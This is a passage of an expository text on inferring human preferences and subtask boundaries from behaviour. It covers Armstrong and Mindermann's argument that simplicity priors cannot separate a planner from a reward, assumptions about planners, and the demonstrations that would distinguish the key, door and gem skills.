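Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour may not reveal their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer wants to divide this policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer can't assume the planner is perfect.

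Many pairs produce the same policy. For the key-door-gem player, they include these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Competent, with some human biases | Having gems |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the observed policy, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the observed policy, 0 for others |
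| Does what the competent planner would do for the opposite reward | Not having gems |

A simplicity prior can't reliably rule out the last four pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of each pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few bits more than describing the pair. Turning the policy into any of the three middle pairs takes only a few more bits. In any reasonable programming language, these three pairs are therefore nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits. The last pair just reverses two signs in the first, so their lengths are close, and the prior can't reliably distinguish someone who wants gems from someone who wants to avoid them and plans backwards.

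Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that it would have to specify human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

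These arguments are weaker than the proof. Human behaviour is complicated, so the reasonable pair may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce a human policy. If people act by pursuing aims with an imperfect planner, the shortest program might reproduce that process, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. But a difference of a few bits would do little to rule them out, and the pair with both signs reversed would still be about as short as the original.

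### How far the argument applies to subtasks

The degenerate pairs resemble degenerate decompositions. A planner that follows a fixed policy without any reward is like using one skill for everything, and a reward for each individual action is like using one skill per action. But in the original game, using one skill for everything took 312 bits and using one per action took 288, compared with 74 for K, D and G, so choosing the shortest description did rule them out.

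The difference comes from what the code allows. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs contain the policy in its most compressed form, whereas a dictionary of whole performances lists every action again. In a general programming language, one skill could store K, D and G internally, call them as needed and present the result as a single unit. Describing that skill would take little more than 74 bits. A large neural network might do something similar. Compression therefore rules out these decompositions only if the code restricts what can happen inside a skill, and that restriction is already an assumption about how demonstrators build their plans.

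Armstrong and Mindermann also start from much more information than a set of recordings contains. Whether the player would skip an open door is a fact about the policy, so further observation can settle it. Their argument is about what remains unsettled once the policy is known. For example, two players could behave identically in every situation even though one has two subtasks, fetching a key and opening a door, while the other has only one, getting through the door, and picks up a key as part of it.

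This ambiguity is harmless if a robot only has to copy the player, but it matters if the robot can do better, for example by opening doors without a key. The robot could then skip the key for the second player, but the first player might have wanted the key. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behavior and doing so to satisfy those preferences.

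Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the actions and their timing unchanged, so it doesn't make segmentation harder. A method could place every boundary correctly and still be wrong about the purpose of each segment.

### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs can't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about each other's aims, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

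A common assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that a person usually chooses the better action but occasionally makes random mistakes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues relied on a version of it to infer that an agent had to dry off before recharging. It works for isolated mistakes but not for habits. Suppose the player's detour around the missing table is seven times less probable than the direct path under this assumption. If the player takes the detour in twenty performances, that record is about 8 × 10¹⁶ times less probable than twenty direct paths, so the observer will conclude that the player wanted to take the detour.

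Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, and Cundy and Filan added the biases that result from planning hierarchically. Hierarchical planning is especially relevant to subtasks because the hierarchy itself can cause mistakes. A player who plans a route to the key before considering the door may choose a key that is close to the starting point but far from the door, whereas a player who plans the whole route would choose differently. Such a mistake could reveal a boundary between K and D even if D always follows K. Under the planning-cost theory, people also have a reason to divide a task that never varies.

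The other remedy is to observe the demonstrator in varied circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that if a person acts optimally, watching them in a sufficiently wide range of environments removes all ambiguity about their reward except its scale and zero point, which don't affect their choices. If the person's planning has unknown flaws, varied observations may not remove the ambiguity. For subtasks, varied demonstrations are therefore most informative when the demonstrator is competent enough to respond sensibly to each change.

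### Demonstrations that would restore the boundary

The most obvious test of the merged skill is to leave the door open and see whether the player skips D, but this doesn't necessarily restore the boundary between K and D. A dictionary of action strings can add K and keep KD, as it did after the ninth performance. If skills are policies that respond to the state, one skill can fetch a key and then open the door only if it is closed. This skill correctly predicts the player's behaviour whether the door is open or closed, without a boundary between the key and the door.

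A performance in which the player collects a gem between fetching the key and opening the door is more useful, because an uninterrupted skill for K and D can't produce the order K, G, D. With this performance added to the original eight, a dictionary of K, D and G gives a total of about 79 bits. Keeping KD as a fourth skill gives 98, and keeping only KD and G while storing the new performance whole gives 99. The experimenter could encourage this order by placing a gem on the way from the key to the door. A performance in which the player already holds a key and only has to open the door would also help, because it would show D without K. Together with the performance in which K occurs alone, it would also make K, D and G the shortest dictionary.

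Once there are 21 routine performances, one exception no longer keeps K and D separate. The shortest description stores K, G, D whole as a special case and merges K and D again. To prevent this, varied performances have to remain a substantial share of the data. In the best case, all 27 sequences of three subtasks are equally common. No code can then identify a sequence in fewer than log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits on average. Coding K, D and G separately already achieves this, so longer skills would add to the dictionary without shortening the encoded demonstrations.
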